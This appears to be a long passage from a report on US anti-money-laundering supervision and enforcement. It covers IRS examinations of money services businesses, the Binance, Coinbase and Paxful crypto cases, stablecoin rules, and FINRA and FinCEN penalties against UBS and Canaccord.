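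In 2007, FinCEN also stopped requiring casinos to report slot-machine jackpots over $10,000, which had made up a significant share of their cash reports. Launderers can't choose to win a jackpot the way they can choose to buy chips, and FinCEN accepted the industry's argument that jackpots carried little risk of laundering, according to its *Final Rule Amending Casino Currency Reporting Requirements Announced*.

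### Two penalties at the Trump Taj Mahal

The Trump Taj Mahal in Atlantic City, New Jersey, paid $477,000 for failing to file cash reports on time between April 1990 and December 1991, according to FinCEN. In 2015 FinCEN fined the same casino $10 million. The casino admitted willfully violating reporting and record-keeping requirements from 2010 to 2012, and US authorities had already identified many of the violations, according to Fortune's *Trump Taj Mahal casino settles U.S. money laundering claims* (2015).

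The casino was in bankruptcy by then, so the penalty became a general unsecured claim. That put the government alongside ordinary creditors, who often recover only part of what they are owed. FinCEN also required periodic outside audits of the casino's AML program, with reports to FinCEN and the casino's board.

The two penalties were for conduct about 20 years apart, so the second does not prove the first had no effect. FinCEN still fines gambling businesses and penalized a card club in fiscal 2025.

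### Money transmitters and their agents

Money services businesses include money transmitters, check cashers, currency exchangers and sellers of money orders. FinCEN guidance puts crypto exchanges in the category too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act Requirements* (2004), most of these businesses count only if they handle more than $1,000 for one person in a day, but a money transmitter counts whatever the amount.

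Like banks, transmitters must have an AML program and report large cash transactions. They must also keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and file a SAR on suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, compared with $5,000 for a bank. They register with FinCEN and renew every two years.

A large transmitter usually works through agents, such as grocers who accept transfers at the counter. A business that is only an agent does not have to register. Instead, the transmitter updates a list of its agents each year and gives it to FinCEN or the IRS on request. This spares many small shops the paperwork, but FinCEN's register does not show where customers hand over cash.

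Agents also make suspicious activity harder to see. Suppose a customer visits five shops in one afternoon, all agents of the same transmitter, and sends $1,900 from each. Each clerk handles one payment below $2,000, and an examiner who visited any one of the shops might find nothing wrong. Only the transmitter could see that the customer had sent $9,500 in total.

In January 2008, FinCEN assessed a $12 million penalty against Sigue, a California money transmitter. Part of Sigue's $15 million payment to the Justice Department satisfied the penalty. Sigue also entered a deferred prosecution agreement for failing to maintain an effective AML program. FinCEN's director used the case to stress that transmitters must exercise "effective oversight and control" over their agents (FinCEN 2008).

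### Why the IRS got the job

The Treasury delegated these examinations to the IRS in December 1992. Congress asked in the USA PATRIOT Act whether the arrangement still made sense. The Treasury's *A Report to Congress in Accordance with §357* (2002) recommended keeping it, citing the IRS's expertise and resources and the lack of any comparable agency that could readily take over. FinCEN had fewer than 300 workers and no regional offices, while the IRS had about 113,000 employees across the country, many of whom already knew how to read a small company's books.

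The IRS also used the reports more than anyone else, running over 740,000 of the roughly 1.1 million searches of the BSA database in 2001. It relied on cash reports to find tax evaders, so it had a reason to want them filed correctly. However, the Treasury was assessing one of its own bureaus, and less favorable evidence already existed.

In December 2000 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the IRS had identified fewer than half of the money services businesses subject to the Bank Secrecy Act. The Congressional Research Service put the total at over 160,000, most of them unregistered and many run by one or two people. The auditors also found that field staff saw Bank Secrecy Act work as outside the IRS's main mission of collecting tax, and that the IRS did no examinations in some regions.

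The IRS responded by creating groups of examiners who did only BSA work. A second audit in March 2004 still found large differences between offices. One reported violations in 50% of its closed cases, while two others reported them in 10% and 11%. Offices that kept fuller records also reported more violations, which suggests that some examiners were more thorough than others, though businesses in one region might also have complied less.

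IRS examiners also often had no access to the SARs that these businesses had filed. Bank examiners use SARs to choose what to test, so IRS examiners without them had much less information for making that choice.

### What an IRS examination involves

In December 2008 FinCEN and the IRS released the *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual for Money Services Businesses*, which they had written with state regulators. Like the bank manual, it has chapters on risk assessment, planning and transaction testing. It also separates examinations of transmitters from examinations of their agents, and covers the use of FinCEN's database to prepare for a visit.

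According to the IRS, an examiner generally visits the business, interviews the compliance officer and the employees who handle transactions, assesses the AML program and inspects the books with "limited transaction testing". The examiner is mostly checking whether the program is adequate. This can reveal that a shop has no written program or failed to report a large cash payment, but it will rarely find a customer who spread transfers among several shops.

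TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact* (2018) lists what the IRS examined in the three fiscal years from 2014 to 2016. The main categories were:

| Type of business | Examinations closed, fiscal 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Agents of money transmitters | 8,313 |
| Check cashers | 8,305 |
| Sellers of money orders, traveler's checks and stored value | 4,425 |
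| Money transmitters themselves | 204 |
| Casinos and card clubs, including those in Nevada and on tribal land | 203 |

The IRS examined about 40 agents for every transmitter. Agents far outnumber transmitters, so the ratio does not by itself show neglect. But an examination of a transmitter's central systems can cover thousands of agents at once, while an examiner visiting an agent could see only a small part of the business.

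The IRS closed about 7,700 BSA examinations a year in this period, excluding its separate reviews of cash reports by other trades. If there were still 160,000 money services businesses, examining each one once would have taken about 21 years. For casinos, which the Treasury counted at about 600 in 2002, the average interval between examinations would have been about nine years. TIGTA's *Indian Tribal Noncompliance with the Bank Secrecy Act Is Effectively Identified* (2008) found that the IRS effectively identified and addressed violations in tribal gaming, a $25 billion industry. Casinos are much easier to supervise than shops that sell money transfers at the counter because they are few and easy to find.

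### How a case reaches FinCEN

An IRS examiner who finds violations of the BSA normally sends the business a letter listing them. The IRS cannot impose civil penalties under the BSA, except over reports on foreign bank accounts, but it can fine car dealers and other businesses under tax law for failing to report large cash payments. Its examiners may not use a BSA examination to ask about a business's tax returns, but they can alert the agency's tax auditors if they come across signs of unpaid tax.

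If the violations look significant or willful, the examiner can propose a referral to FinCEN. One of six IRS policy analysts reviews the file and may reject it, return it for more work or forward it. FinCEN then decides whether to impose a penalty, send a warning letter, ask for another examination or close the case.

TIGTA followed the 116 referrals that examiners submitted in fiscal 2014 to 2016:

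- The analysts had forwarded 80 of them to FinCEN by the end of 2017.
- FinCEN had imposed penalties in six of those 80 cases and sent warning letters in 11.
- It was still deciding 49 cases.

Much of the delay occurred while analysts had the cases. Of the 80 cases with usable dates (not the same 80 that reached FinCEN), 61 spent more than 180 days with an analyst, and those 61 averaged 508 days. FinCEN managers told the auditors that age was the main reason they might not pursue a referral, since many were two to four years old on arrival. The analysts blamed the delay on examiners' errors, which forced them to return files. In 2017 the IRS set its analysts a limit of 180 business days.

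Criminal referrals also had little success. Examiners sent 40 to the IRS's criminal investigators, who declined 25 and later dropped seven of the 15 they accepted. Three had reached the Justice Department. The investigators often explained that federal prosecutors wanted cases that would appeal to a jury, or that the owner could plead ignorance of the law.

### The finding of minimal impact

TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 140 of the 24,212 BSA cases that the IRS closed in the three years. Examiners had found violations in 105 of them (75%), and each of those businesses received only a letter. Of the 105 businesses, 43 had been examined before, and 41 of the 43 had violations both times, including 26 that repeated the same violation. The examiners referred none of the 105 to FinCEN, although the auditors thought they should have referred the 26 repeat cases.

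Some examiners were frustrated, and two called the reviews a "waste of time" when they kept finding the same violations. The law allows a penalty of up to $500 for each negligent violation, but FinCEN imposed none in the three years and the IRS referred no cases for penalties. At $500 each, the 383 violations in the sample would have brought $191,500 in penalties, or about $1,800 per business, which is small for a bank but noticeable for a shop that cashes checks.

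The examinations cost about $84 million in labor, or roughly $3,500 each. Including reviews of cash reports from other trades, the program cost about $97 million and led to $39 million in penalties. The shortfall is weak evidence that the program failed, because a program that persuaded every business to comply would collect no penalties.

The repeat violations are better evidence because they show that a letter often failed to correct a problem, even when the business knew that an examiner had found it. But the IRS may have chosen to revisit businesses because of their past violations, and the auditors had no comparison group of similar businesses that the IRS had never examined. The sample therefore supports the narrower conclusion that letters alone did little for businesses with persistent problems.

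The auditors also found a benefit in using the tax agency. Leads from the BSA program contributed to 2,992 tax examinations, which produced $226 million in additional tax assessments. By the end of 2017, taxpayers had paid $77 million of that in full. Some of the assessments may have had causes other than these leads, and collecting unpaid tax does not show that the businesses got better at spotting launderers.

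TIGTA recommended that the IRS work with FinCEN to obtain the power to impose penalties, or move its staff to more productive work. The IRS disagreed, partly because FinCEN wanted to keep that power so that penalties would be consistent across all the agencies that examine for it. Consistency matters when a penalty could ruin a company, but it is a less convincing reason to deny examiners the power to impose a $500 fine, particularly when FinCEN was not imposing such fines on anyone. A fixed schedule of small fines, with an appeal to FinCEN, would have kept penalties consistent and let examiners do more than send a letter.

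A later TIGTA audit, from its fiscal 2020 plan, found that the program had examined only a few crypto exchanges. The program's staff had already fallen from the equivalent of 376 full-time employees in fiscal 2014 to 288 in fiscal 2016. The IRS as a whole shrank by about a quarter in the first half of 2025, from 102,000 employees to fewer than 76,000 (CFO Dive, 2025). Those figures don't count BSA examiners separately, but an agency short of staff for tax returns is unlikely to assign many examiners to check cashers.

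### State examiners as an alternative

States license money transmitters and examine them under their own laws. In September 2004 New York's banking superintendent, Diana Taylor, urged Congress to let states enforce the BSA against these businesses as well. The IRS instead offered closer cooperation and began negotiating a model agreement with the states that would include federal training for state examiners, according to the Congressional Research Service.

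State regulators can refuse or withdraw the license a transmitter needs to operate, which the IRS cannot do. But a transmitter with agents in 40 states could face 40 separate examinations of the same software. States can avoid this by examining a company jointly, with one team reviewing its central systems and sharing the findings. Each state's own examiners can then test local agents. This division of work suits transmitters much better than thousands of unconnected visits to shops, since the central systems are where someone could detect a customer who uses several agents.

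The common manual gave state and federal teams the same procedures. State banking agencies contributed to it through their national associations, according to *FinCEN and IRS Release MSB BSA/AML Examination Manual*, a notice from the Money Transmitter Regulators Association. When the manual was new, the IRS still did not fully coordinate its examination schedule with the states, so one business could receive two similar examinations while others received none. Even when examinations are joint, FinCEN remains responsible for BSA penalties, and a state cannot use license revocation against a transmitter that never applied for a license.

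### Banks that close transmitters' accounts

A transmitter needs a bank account to move customers' money from the agents who collect it to the agents who pay it out. That account is high-risk for the bank, and the bank's own examiners may want to inspect it. Larkfield, the invented bank, has a dozen such accounts.

If each of those accounts earned Larkfield $5,000 a year, they would bring in $60,000 in all, but another analyst to monitor them would cost $100,000. Closing the accounts would be cheaper and would also remove the risk of another bad examination. Some banks have closed transmitters' accounts for reasons like these, even when the businesses had done nothing wrong. In April 2005 federal agencies issued joint guidance on providing banking services to money services businesses. Banks can learn from such guidance how much checking examiners expect, but a small account may still earn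 less than it costs to monitor.

A money transmitter that loses its bank account may keep operating by moving to a bank with weaker controls or carrying more of its cash by hand. Either way, the government loses the first bank's monitoring and has to rely more on IRS examiners, who visit rarely.

### From rule to penalty

The Taj Mahal's first penalty came at least nine years after federal cash-reporting rules began to cover casinos. Those rules date from 1985 or earlier, and FinCEN, which announced the penalty, began administering the BSA in October 1994. Another casino may have paid a penalty sooner. The Taj Mahal's $10 million penalty came 30 years after Nevada's exemption.

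The delay was shorter for transmitters. Money services businesses began filing SARs in January 2002, and FinCEN penalized Sigue, a money transmitter, six years later, though it may have fined a smaller transmitter before then. The manual for examining money services businesses came out 11 months after Sigue's penalty.

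## Crypto exchanges under bank-style rules

The Treasury treats most crypto exchanges as money transmitters, so they fall under the same rules as shops that send cash abroad, and the IRS is their federal examiner. Two of the largest exchanges broke those rules, Binance by serving Americans without registering. Coinbase was licensed and examined, but its controls didn't keep up with its growth.

### An old definition for a new business

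Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital tokens that people can transfer over a shared ledger called a blockchain. No US law on money laundering mentioned them when FinCEN (2013) issued guidance on how its existing rules applied. Those rules defined money transmission as accepting "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sending it to another person or place. FinCEN reasoned that a token people can exchange for dollars is such a substitute. It sorted the people who handle these tokens into three roles:

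- A user obtains tokens to buy goods or services, and has no duties under the rules.
- An exchanger is in the business of swapping tokens for money or for other tokens, and is a money transmitter.
- An administrator is in the business of issuing tokens and can withdraw them from circulation, and is also a money transmitter.

Under the 2013 guidance, someone who creates bitcoin by running computers and spends it on furniture is a user, but that person becomes a money transmitter by selling the bitcoin for dollars.

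Perkins Coie's *New FinCEN Guidance Changes Regulatory Landscape* describes the guidance as an apparent attempt to close a gap left by FinCEN's rules on prepaid products, under which some virtual currency programs had no anti-money-laundering duties. Interpreting an old definition was much faster than asking Congress for a new one. But it made the IRS the examiner for exchanges, though the agency had no particular knowledge of their business, and auditors later found that it had examined only a few of them.

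The guidance left two problems. First, people who keep tokens in software on their own computers can pay each other without a firm in the middle, so nobody has to identify them or file a SAR. Second, FinCEN's rules cover foreign exchanges that do business "wholly or in substantial part within the United States", but an examiner cannot easily visit one that has not registered and keeps its records abroad.

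In 2020, FinCEN proposed extending its rules to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to crypto. It later withdrew the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### How Binance kept its American customers

Binance opened in July 2017 and soon became one of the world's largest exchanges. It never registered with FinCEN, although its main site had more than a million American users. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) describes how Binance kept those users.

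For its first two years, Binance did nothing to block Americans. From the summer of 2019 it checked visitors' IP addresses, but a customer with an American IP address could continue by certifying that they were not a US person. Binance accepted these certifications until January 2021, even when its own records contradicted them.

Binance staff told some of the biggest traders to hide their location with a virtual private network and asked others for new identity documents in the name of an offshore company. In late 2020 a senior manager had an employee relabel American customers in an internal database as "UNKWN". Binance had a strong reason to keep its American customers, since one of them accounted for 12% of all trading on the site in October 2020.

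Binance also had an American affiliate, Binance.us, which registered with FinCEN in December 2019. A 2018 presentation to senior managers had proposed creating an American company to attract regulators' attention and absorb the fines. Managers rejected the idea in a message to its author, but FinCEN concluded that Binance's later conduct served the same aim. For much of the period, Binance.us staff had to go through Binance staff in China to get key data about their own business, even when answering American regulators. An examiner at Binance.us would therefore have depended on staff at Binance, which was not registered.

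### Customers behind other customers

Binance let some brokers open an unlimited number of sub-accounts for their own clients, who traded on Binance without registering there. Until the end of 2021, Binance did not ask these brokers to confirm that they checked their clients. One American trading firm had changed its registration with Binance three times to avoid the rules. It then became a client of such a broker and kept trading on Binance.

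FinCEN used public information to review about half of the roughly 100 brokers that remained in November 2022. Six were American firms, 16 showed clear signs of serving Americans, and 22 appeared to place no restrictions on American customers. Suex, a Russian exchange that the Treasury later sanctioned for handling criminal proceeds, operated for years through Binance accounts, including sub-accounts it had opened itself.

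Binance wrote its first AML program in July 2018, a year after opening. The program prohibited relationships with unlicensed casinos, yet Binance exchanged over $1 billion directly with gambling services. Until August 2021 a new customer could open an account with only an email address and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day. BestMixer, a service that disguised the origin of bitcoin, moved more than $40 million through Binance by splitting it into thousands of transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin, a form of structuring in which the exchange rather than the law set the threshold.

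An independent test in March 2020 covered 31 accounts, excluded every customer who had given only an email address, and tested no transactions. Binance filed no SARs, and FinCEN found well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported. A program-adequacy review that only confirmed that a written program and an audit existed would have missed nearly all the important problems.

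The Binance case is good evidence that investigators can reach an unregistered foreign firm, because FinCEN's investigation did not begin with an examination, a police tip or a disclosure by Binance. But the case came six years after the firm opened.

### The pleas and the monitors

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in a case covering violations of the BSA and US sanctions law, and failure to register as a money transmitting business, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective AML program and resigned. He spent four months in jail, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

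Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion in all. FinCEN's share was nominally $3.4 billion, but FinCEN credited $2.47 billion that Binance was paying to the Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and suspended another $150 million as long as Binance kept its promises. That left $780 million to pay FinCEN.

Binance accepted one monitor under its guilty plea and another under FinCEN's order. FinCEN's terms address some weaknesses of hired consultants. Binance had to propose at least three candidates, FinCEN chose among them, and the chosen firm cannot work for Binance for two years after its five-year term as monitor. The monitor also proposes the consultant for a lookback over transactions from 2018 to 2022. If the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommends a SAR, Binance must file it, whereas Bank of America kept the final decision on filing in its own lookbacks.

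Another term, concerning the brokers, requires a consultant to check whether Binance has identified every user who can move funds on or off the platform or trade on its central order book, including users of sub-accounts.

The Treasury's monitor was still in place in 2026. In a letter dated April 19, the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews after media reports that Iran's government had moved money through the exchange. Binance promised to cooperate fully, but its chief compliance officer was looking to leave and other senior compliance staff had already left, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that a group of Senate Democrats also pressed the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight.

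In October 2026 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, said officials were reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 agreement. He declined to give details and did not accuse Binance of a breach. The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* adds that a breach could revive the original charges and lead to billions of dollars in further fines. Binance has said that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its workforce, work on compliance, but that figure doesn't show how much illicit activity they detect.

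### How Coinbase fell behind under supervision

New York created the first state license for crypto businesses in 2015. Coinbase obtained one in 2017, along with a money transmitter license. Coinbase also signed an agreement accepting oversight by the state regulator, DFS.

Examiners began a review of Coinbase in May 2020, covering July 2018 to December 2019. DFS found serious faults in customer due diligence, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. A retail customer's file often held little more than a copy of a photo ID. Coinbase also could not show that anyone had validated its monitoring system, as state rules required.

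The examiners delivered their report in September 2020, while Coinbase was growing quickly. Its monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. At a steady rate, they would have doubled about every five months and more than tripled between the end of the period under review and the report. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, and more than 14,000 customers awaiting closer checks.

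DFS put outsiders into the company in two steps, both before any settlement:

1. After the examination it required Coinbase to hire a consultant, who reported in February 2021. Coinbase adopted a repair plan, but the backlog grew anyway.
2. In February 2022 the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding under which Coinbase had to retain a monitor that DFS selected. The monitor started in April and reported to DFS in August.

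HSBC and TD Bank got monitors as part of their settlements. Coinbase's license let New York require one before settling, so when the state settled with Coinbase in January 2023, it already had an independent account of which repairs had worked. Coinbase paid a $50 million fine and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance over two years. It also kept the monitor for at least one more year, according to Mintz's *Coinbase Reaches $100 Million Settlement with NYS Department of Financial Services* (2023).

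A few outside contractors closed more than 73,000 alerts to help clear the backlog. An audit firm later found that more than half of those decisions failed a quality check, so those alerts needed another review. A regulator who tracked only the number of open alerts would have seen a large improvement. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase* notes that Coinbase's own reviewers spotted problems in March 2022, but the company did not tell the state until July, even though the February memorandum required it to report such issues as they arose.

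Supervision did not prevent the failure at Coinbase, where some of the faults had been known since 2018. But it let New York's regulator see the problem while it was happening, which no American regulator did at Binance.

### A small platform that could not pay

On December 9, 2025, FinCEN announced a $3.5 million penalty against Paxful, a marketplace where people traded crypto directly with each other. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Imposes $3.5 Million Civil Penalty Against Paxful for BSA Violations* (2026) reports that Paxful had more than 4 million users between February 2015 and April 2023. Paxful admitted to willfully failing to register, maintain an effective AML program and file required suspicious activity reports, according to Orrick's *FinCEN fines virtual currency platform $3.5M for BSA violations* (2025). The penalty was less than 1% of the more than $500 million in suspicious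 activity that FinCEN linked to Paxful.

Paxful also pleaded guilty and agreed to a $4 million criminal penalty, compared with a potential $112.5 million (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The firm was winding down and had little money. A fine does little to correct a firm that has stopped trading. An examiner visiting in 2016 could have asked why a money transmitter had not registered or filed any SARs, but only if someone had noticed that the firm existed.

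### A separate path for stablecoin issuers

A payment stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created a federal framework for these tokens and made their issuers a category of financial institution under the BSA.

The Act also puts issuers that belong to a bank under the bank's federal regulator, and nonbank issuers with federal approval under the OCC. Smaller issuers can choose a state regulator, but generally have to move to federal oversight once they have more than $10 billion of tokens in circulation. These agencies can add BSA checks to their other examinations, as they do at banks. The IRS is already responsible for BSA checks at most firms without a federal bank supervisor, so it could still have a role at state-supervised issuers unless the Treasury assigns that work elsewhere.

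FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed the detailed rules on April 8, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, issuers would move from the money services category to their own category. They would need an AML program, and customer due diligence would generally apply only to people who deal directly with the issuer.

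Suppose a stablecoin issuer sells a million tokens to a trading firm, which resells them to 5,000 people. Under the proposed rules, the issuer would have to identify the firm but not the 5,000 buyers. It would still need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. The issuer could therefore stop a transfer between people it has never identified, which a bank cannot do once its customers withdraw cash.

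Covington's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT and Sanctions Framework* (2026) notes that the proposal would also implement the first federal requirement that a particular type of American firm maintain an effective sanctions compliance program. Other firms must obey sanctions but have no general duty to run a compliance program.

The proposal leaves out the Act's rules on identifying customers, which Sidley expected the government to handle separately (*FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*). Comments were due by June 9, 2026, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), and the proposed duties are not binding until the Treasury finalizes them. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

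### What compute providers have in common with exchanges

Compute providers, which rent out processing power, can also grow too fast for regular examinations to keep up. Coinbase's examiners were right about 2019, but their findings were out of date by the time they reported. An examiner of a fast-growing provider would need current figures on customers and unresolved checks between visits, and the power to return early when those figures jump.

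A provider may also keep its customer records with an affiliate in another country. Binance.us shows that registering the local company is not enough if its staff have to ask someone abroad for the records. A license could require the local company to hold the records itself, or at least to produce them on request.

Compute resellers are probably the closest parallel. Suppose a reseller rents 8,000 chips in one account and divides them among 40 clients. The provider has checked the reseller but knows nothing about the clients, who could include one it rejected last month. FinCEN addressed the same problem at Binance by requiring it to identify everyone who could use the platform. An equivalent rule for compute would require providers to identify everyone who can run work on their chips. Resellers would have a legitimate objection, because their client lists are valuable to a provider that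 also competes with them.

The comparison is weakest for technical records. FinCEN had to learn to read internet addresses, trading connections and blockchains, and it required Binance's monitor to have experience in blockchain analysis. But a blockchain such as bitcoin's is public, so FinCEN could trace payments between Binance and casinos without relying on the exchange's own account of them. A computing provider keeps its usage logs on its own systems, so an examiner would have to get them from the provider and then find some way to check that they were complete, such as comparing them with power bills or chip purchases.

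## FINRA as examiner of broker-dealers

Broker-dealers buy and sell securities for customers. Many also hold customers' cash and wire it abroad, so launderers can use a brokerage account much as they would a bank account. The United States has about 3,300 of these firms, with some $6.4 trillion in assets, according to Treasury figures cited in Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Imposes Record Penalty On Broker-Dealer*. FINRA, a not-for-profit organization funded by its member firms, examines them day to day.

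### How a private body enforces a federal law

FINRA's Rule 3310 requires each member firm to have a written AML program "reasonably designed to achieve and monitor" compliance with the BSA. The required parts resemble those of a bank's program, and the firm must normally have its program tested independently every calendar year.

A FinCEN regulation requires broker-dealers to follow their self-regulatory organization's AML rules. A firm that breaks FINRA Rule 3310 may therefore also break a federal regulation, which gives the rule much of its force even though FINRA is a private body.

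FINRA's examiners visit members on a recurring cycle and return sooner to riskier firms. If they find serious violations, the firm can settle by signing a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, in which it typically consents to FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. FINRA publishes these settlements, so outsiders can learn about failures that would usually stay confidential in a bank's examination report. A firm that contests the charges goes before a FINRA hearing panel and can later appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

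The SEC and FinCEN can also act against a broker directly, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) examines brokers that trade futures for customers. UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, answered to FINRA and all three of these agencies.

### The software UBS promised

From 2004, the brokerage's monitoring software lacked basic information about wires in foreign currencies. For example, if a customer sent the equivalent of $400,000 in euros to a company in Cyprus from an ordinary brokerage account, which could hold only dollars, the software would show $400,000 leaving the account but not the currency, the recipient or the country.

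In December 2018 FinCEN fined UBS $14.5 million over this gap and other failures, and FINRA fined it $4.5 million. UBS had told FinCEN it expected new software by mid-2019. Within weeks of the settlement its senior executives knew they would miss that date, but UBS did not tell FinCEN.

In the meantime, UBS relied on a manual report that covered only commodities accounts. FinCEN says that to produce it, staff went through a dozen steps, queried four systems and copied the results into a spreadsheet. In one run, nearly half the records lacked a valid account number. Staff were supposed to produce the report every quarter, but two runs covered almost all of 2019. Wires from other types of account sometimes appeared in the report by accident, and staff closed those alerts as "generated in error" without checking whether anyone else was monitoring the wires.

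UBS began using the new software in March 2021. As with Larkfield's, some transfers never reached it. UBS had connected it to an incomplete feed of the day's wires, and one team had changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which kept the relabeled wires out. UBS had no process for reporting wires that failed to arrive, and its monthly checks on the software's performance found nothing wrong.

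When UBS finally counted, using one month of data, it found that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires had bypassed the software and about another 12% lacked some information about the other party. FINRA found that about 33% of the wires had bypassed the software in retail accounts approved to trade foreign currency.

From January 2019 through June 2023, UBS failed to monitor properly more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires worth over $10.5 billion. (FinCEN's announcement of the penalty uses the looser figure of over 50,000.)

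### What FINRA's examinations did in between

During a routine examination after the 2018 settlement, FINRA's examiners discovered that UBS had not fixed the monitoring. FinCEN had accepted UBS's assurance, and it learned of the failures only through an investigation that, according to its penalty announcement, it opened "following a regulatory examination".

The spreadsheet behind UBS's manual report contained code to flag any household that wired more than $300,000 in foreign currency in a month. For roughly two years the code undercounted the wires and failed to flag hundreds of transactions. Staff discovered the error in late 2020 but did not immediately try to find out what they had missed. UBS began a lookback in December 2020, after FINRA asked about the error during an examination.

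That lookback produced no SARs. FinCEN later reviewed the cases and found that some investigators had not addressed the question that prompted the investigation. One alert concerned wires to a Venezuelan financial institution with no identified sender. The investigator asked the branch who had sent the money, got no reply and did not find out. Another customer's owner was under investigation for money laundering, and a UBS affiliate had already decided to drop the customer. UBS's own staff did this review, so they had the same conflict of interest as a hired consultant, and probably a stronger one.

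FINRA's questions prompted a review, but the review reached the wrong conclusion. The new software went live three months later with its own faults, which UBS acknowledged in mid-2022, after FinCEN, FINRA and the SEC had all pressed it on whether the software was monitoring the wires. The monitoring did not work properly until 2023.

Two simple checks could have shortened this. In the summer of 2019, an examiner could have asked to see the software UBS had promised for that summer. In the spring of 2021, an examiner could have compared one month of wires in the payment records with those in the software, as the FDIC's specialist did at Larkfield. UBS's own one-month count shows that the comparison would have exposed the gap. An examiner who relied on UBS's internal auditors would have missed it, because their 2020 report wrongly concluded that the interim controls were adequate.

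### Customers whom UBS rated low-risk

The case also involved an outdated customer file. One customer was a professor at an American institution when he opened his account in 2008, and UBS rated him low-risk. In 2013 he moved to Russia to join a technical university supported by the Russian government. Between 2014 and 2022 he received more than $2 million from an account in Russia. Two of the wires set off alerts, but staff closed them because public reports showed that he worked at the university. His file still described him as an American professor until 2022, when UBS corrected it during a review of its Russian business after the invasion of Ukraine.

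An examiner might have found every required form in the professor's file, because the error appeared only when someone compared the file with the account's activity.

Brokers also face schemes that banks rarely see. A handful of people opened more than 40 UBS accounts for dozens of shell companies, which let them claim larger shares of new stock offerings. UBS missed the common ownership for more than a decade and detected the scheme only after a regulator asked about one of the accounts.

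Late detection made the reports less useful. In December 2020 Mexican prosecutors announced arrest warrants for two people behind one corporate customer, but UBS did not report that customer's suspicious wires from 2019 and 2020 until February 2024. FinCEN identified hundreds of transactions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that UBS had reported late, inaccurately or not at all. The SEC counted thousands of transactions reported late, worth about $250 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*. That is about 2% of the value of the unmonitored wires, so most of the money may have been legitimate.

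### The 2026 penalties

On August 3, 2026, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS, which admitted willful violations. FINRA and the SEC each took $20 million and the CFTC $8 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. FinCEN counted those sums toward its penalty, which left $77 million for the Treasury. FinCEN may waive up to $15 million of that if UBS spends the money on an outside review of its AML program and the resulting improvements.

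FinCEN's penalty was large by the law's own measure. The maximum for a willful program violation is $71,545 a day, and the violations lasted 1,642 days:

1,642 × $71,545 ≈ $117 million.

The rest had to come from other charges, such as the late SARs. But $125 million is less than one day's revenue for the parent group, which took in $49.6 billion in 2025.

The outside review addresses the failures more directly than the fine does. FinCEN can veto UBS's choice of consultant and name accounts the consultant must test. The sample must include customers UBS rated medium or low risk, a group that would have included the professor. The consultant must test once at the start and again after UBS has made its changes, to see whether they work. FinCEN had no such check in 2018. In a separate lookback, UBS must file any SAR that the consultant or FinCEN recommends.

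### Canaccord's unread reports

Five months before the UBS case, FinCEN had set the previous record for a broker-dealer with an $80 million penalty against Canaccord Genuity. Canaccord was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell particular stocks. According to Gibson Dunn, FinCEN thought this role put Canaccord in a good position to spot warning signs in those stocks.

Until late 2021, four employees with other duties and no previous AML experience reviewed more than 100 kinds of report that ran to thousands or millions of lines a year. Some important reports went unread for as long as four years. FinCEN found that the firm had failed to file at least 160 required SARs and that repeated examinations had given management "ample notice" of the problems.

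When regulators asked for records, Canaccord allegedly backdated nearly 400 documents. Examiners rely heavily on such records to judge whether a program is adequate. A signed and dated review sheet is the usual evidence that someone read a report, so an examiner who accepts it without further checks could pass a firm where nobody read the reports. Examiners could get better evidence by checking when staff created the computer files or by asking a reviewer to explain a particular decision.

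FINRA and the SEC each imposed a $20 million penalty. FinCEN again credited both amounts and suspended another $5 million pending a lookback. FINRA settled separately with two individuals. One had been responsible for an inadequate AML program from at least October 2016 to December 2022. FINRA found that the other had delegated the review of surveillance reports and ignored signs that nobody was doing it.

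### Firms that settle twice

FINRA says it uses "progressive discipline", with heavier sanctions for repeat violations. The results have been uneven across three firms that settled AML cases with it for a second time.

| Firm | First AML fine from FINRA | Second AML fine from FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| UBS Financial Services | $4.5 million, 2018 | $20 million, 2026 |
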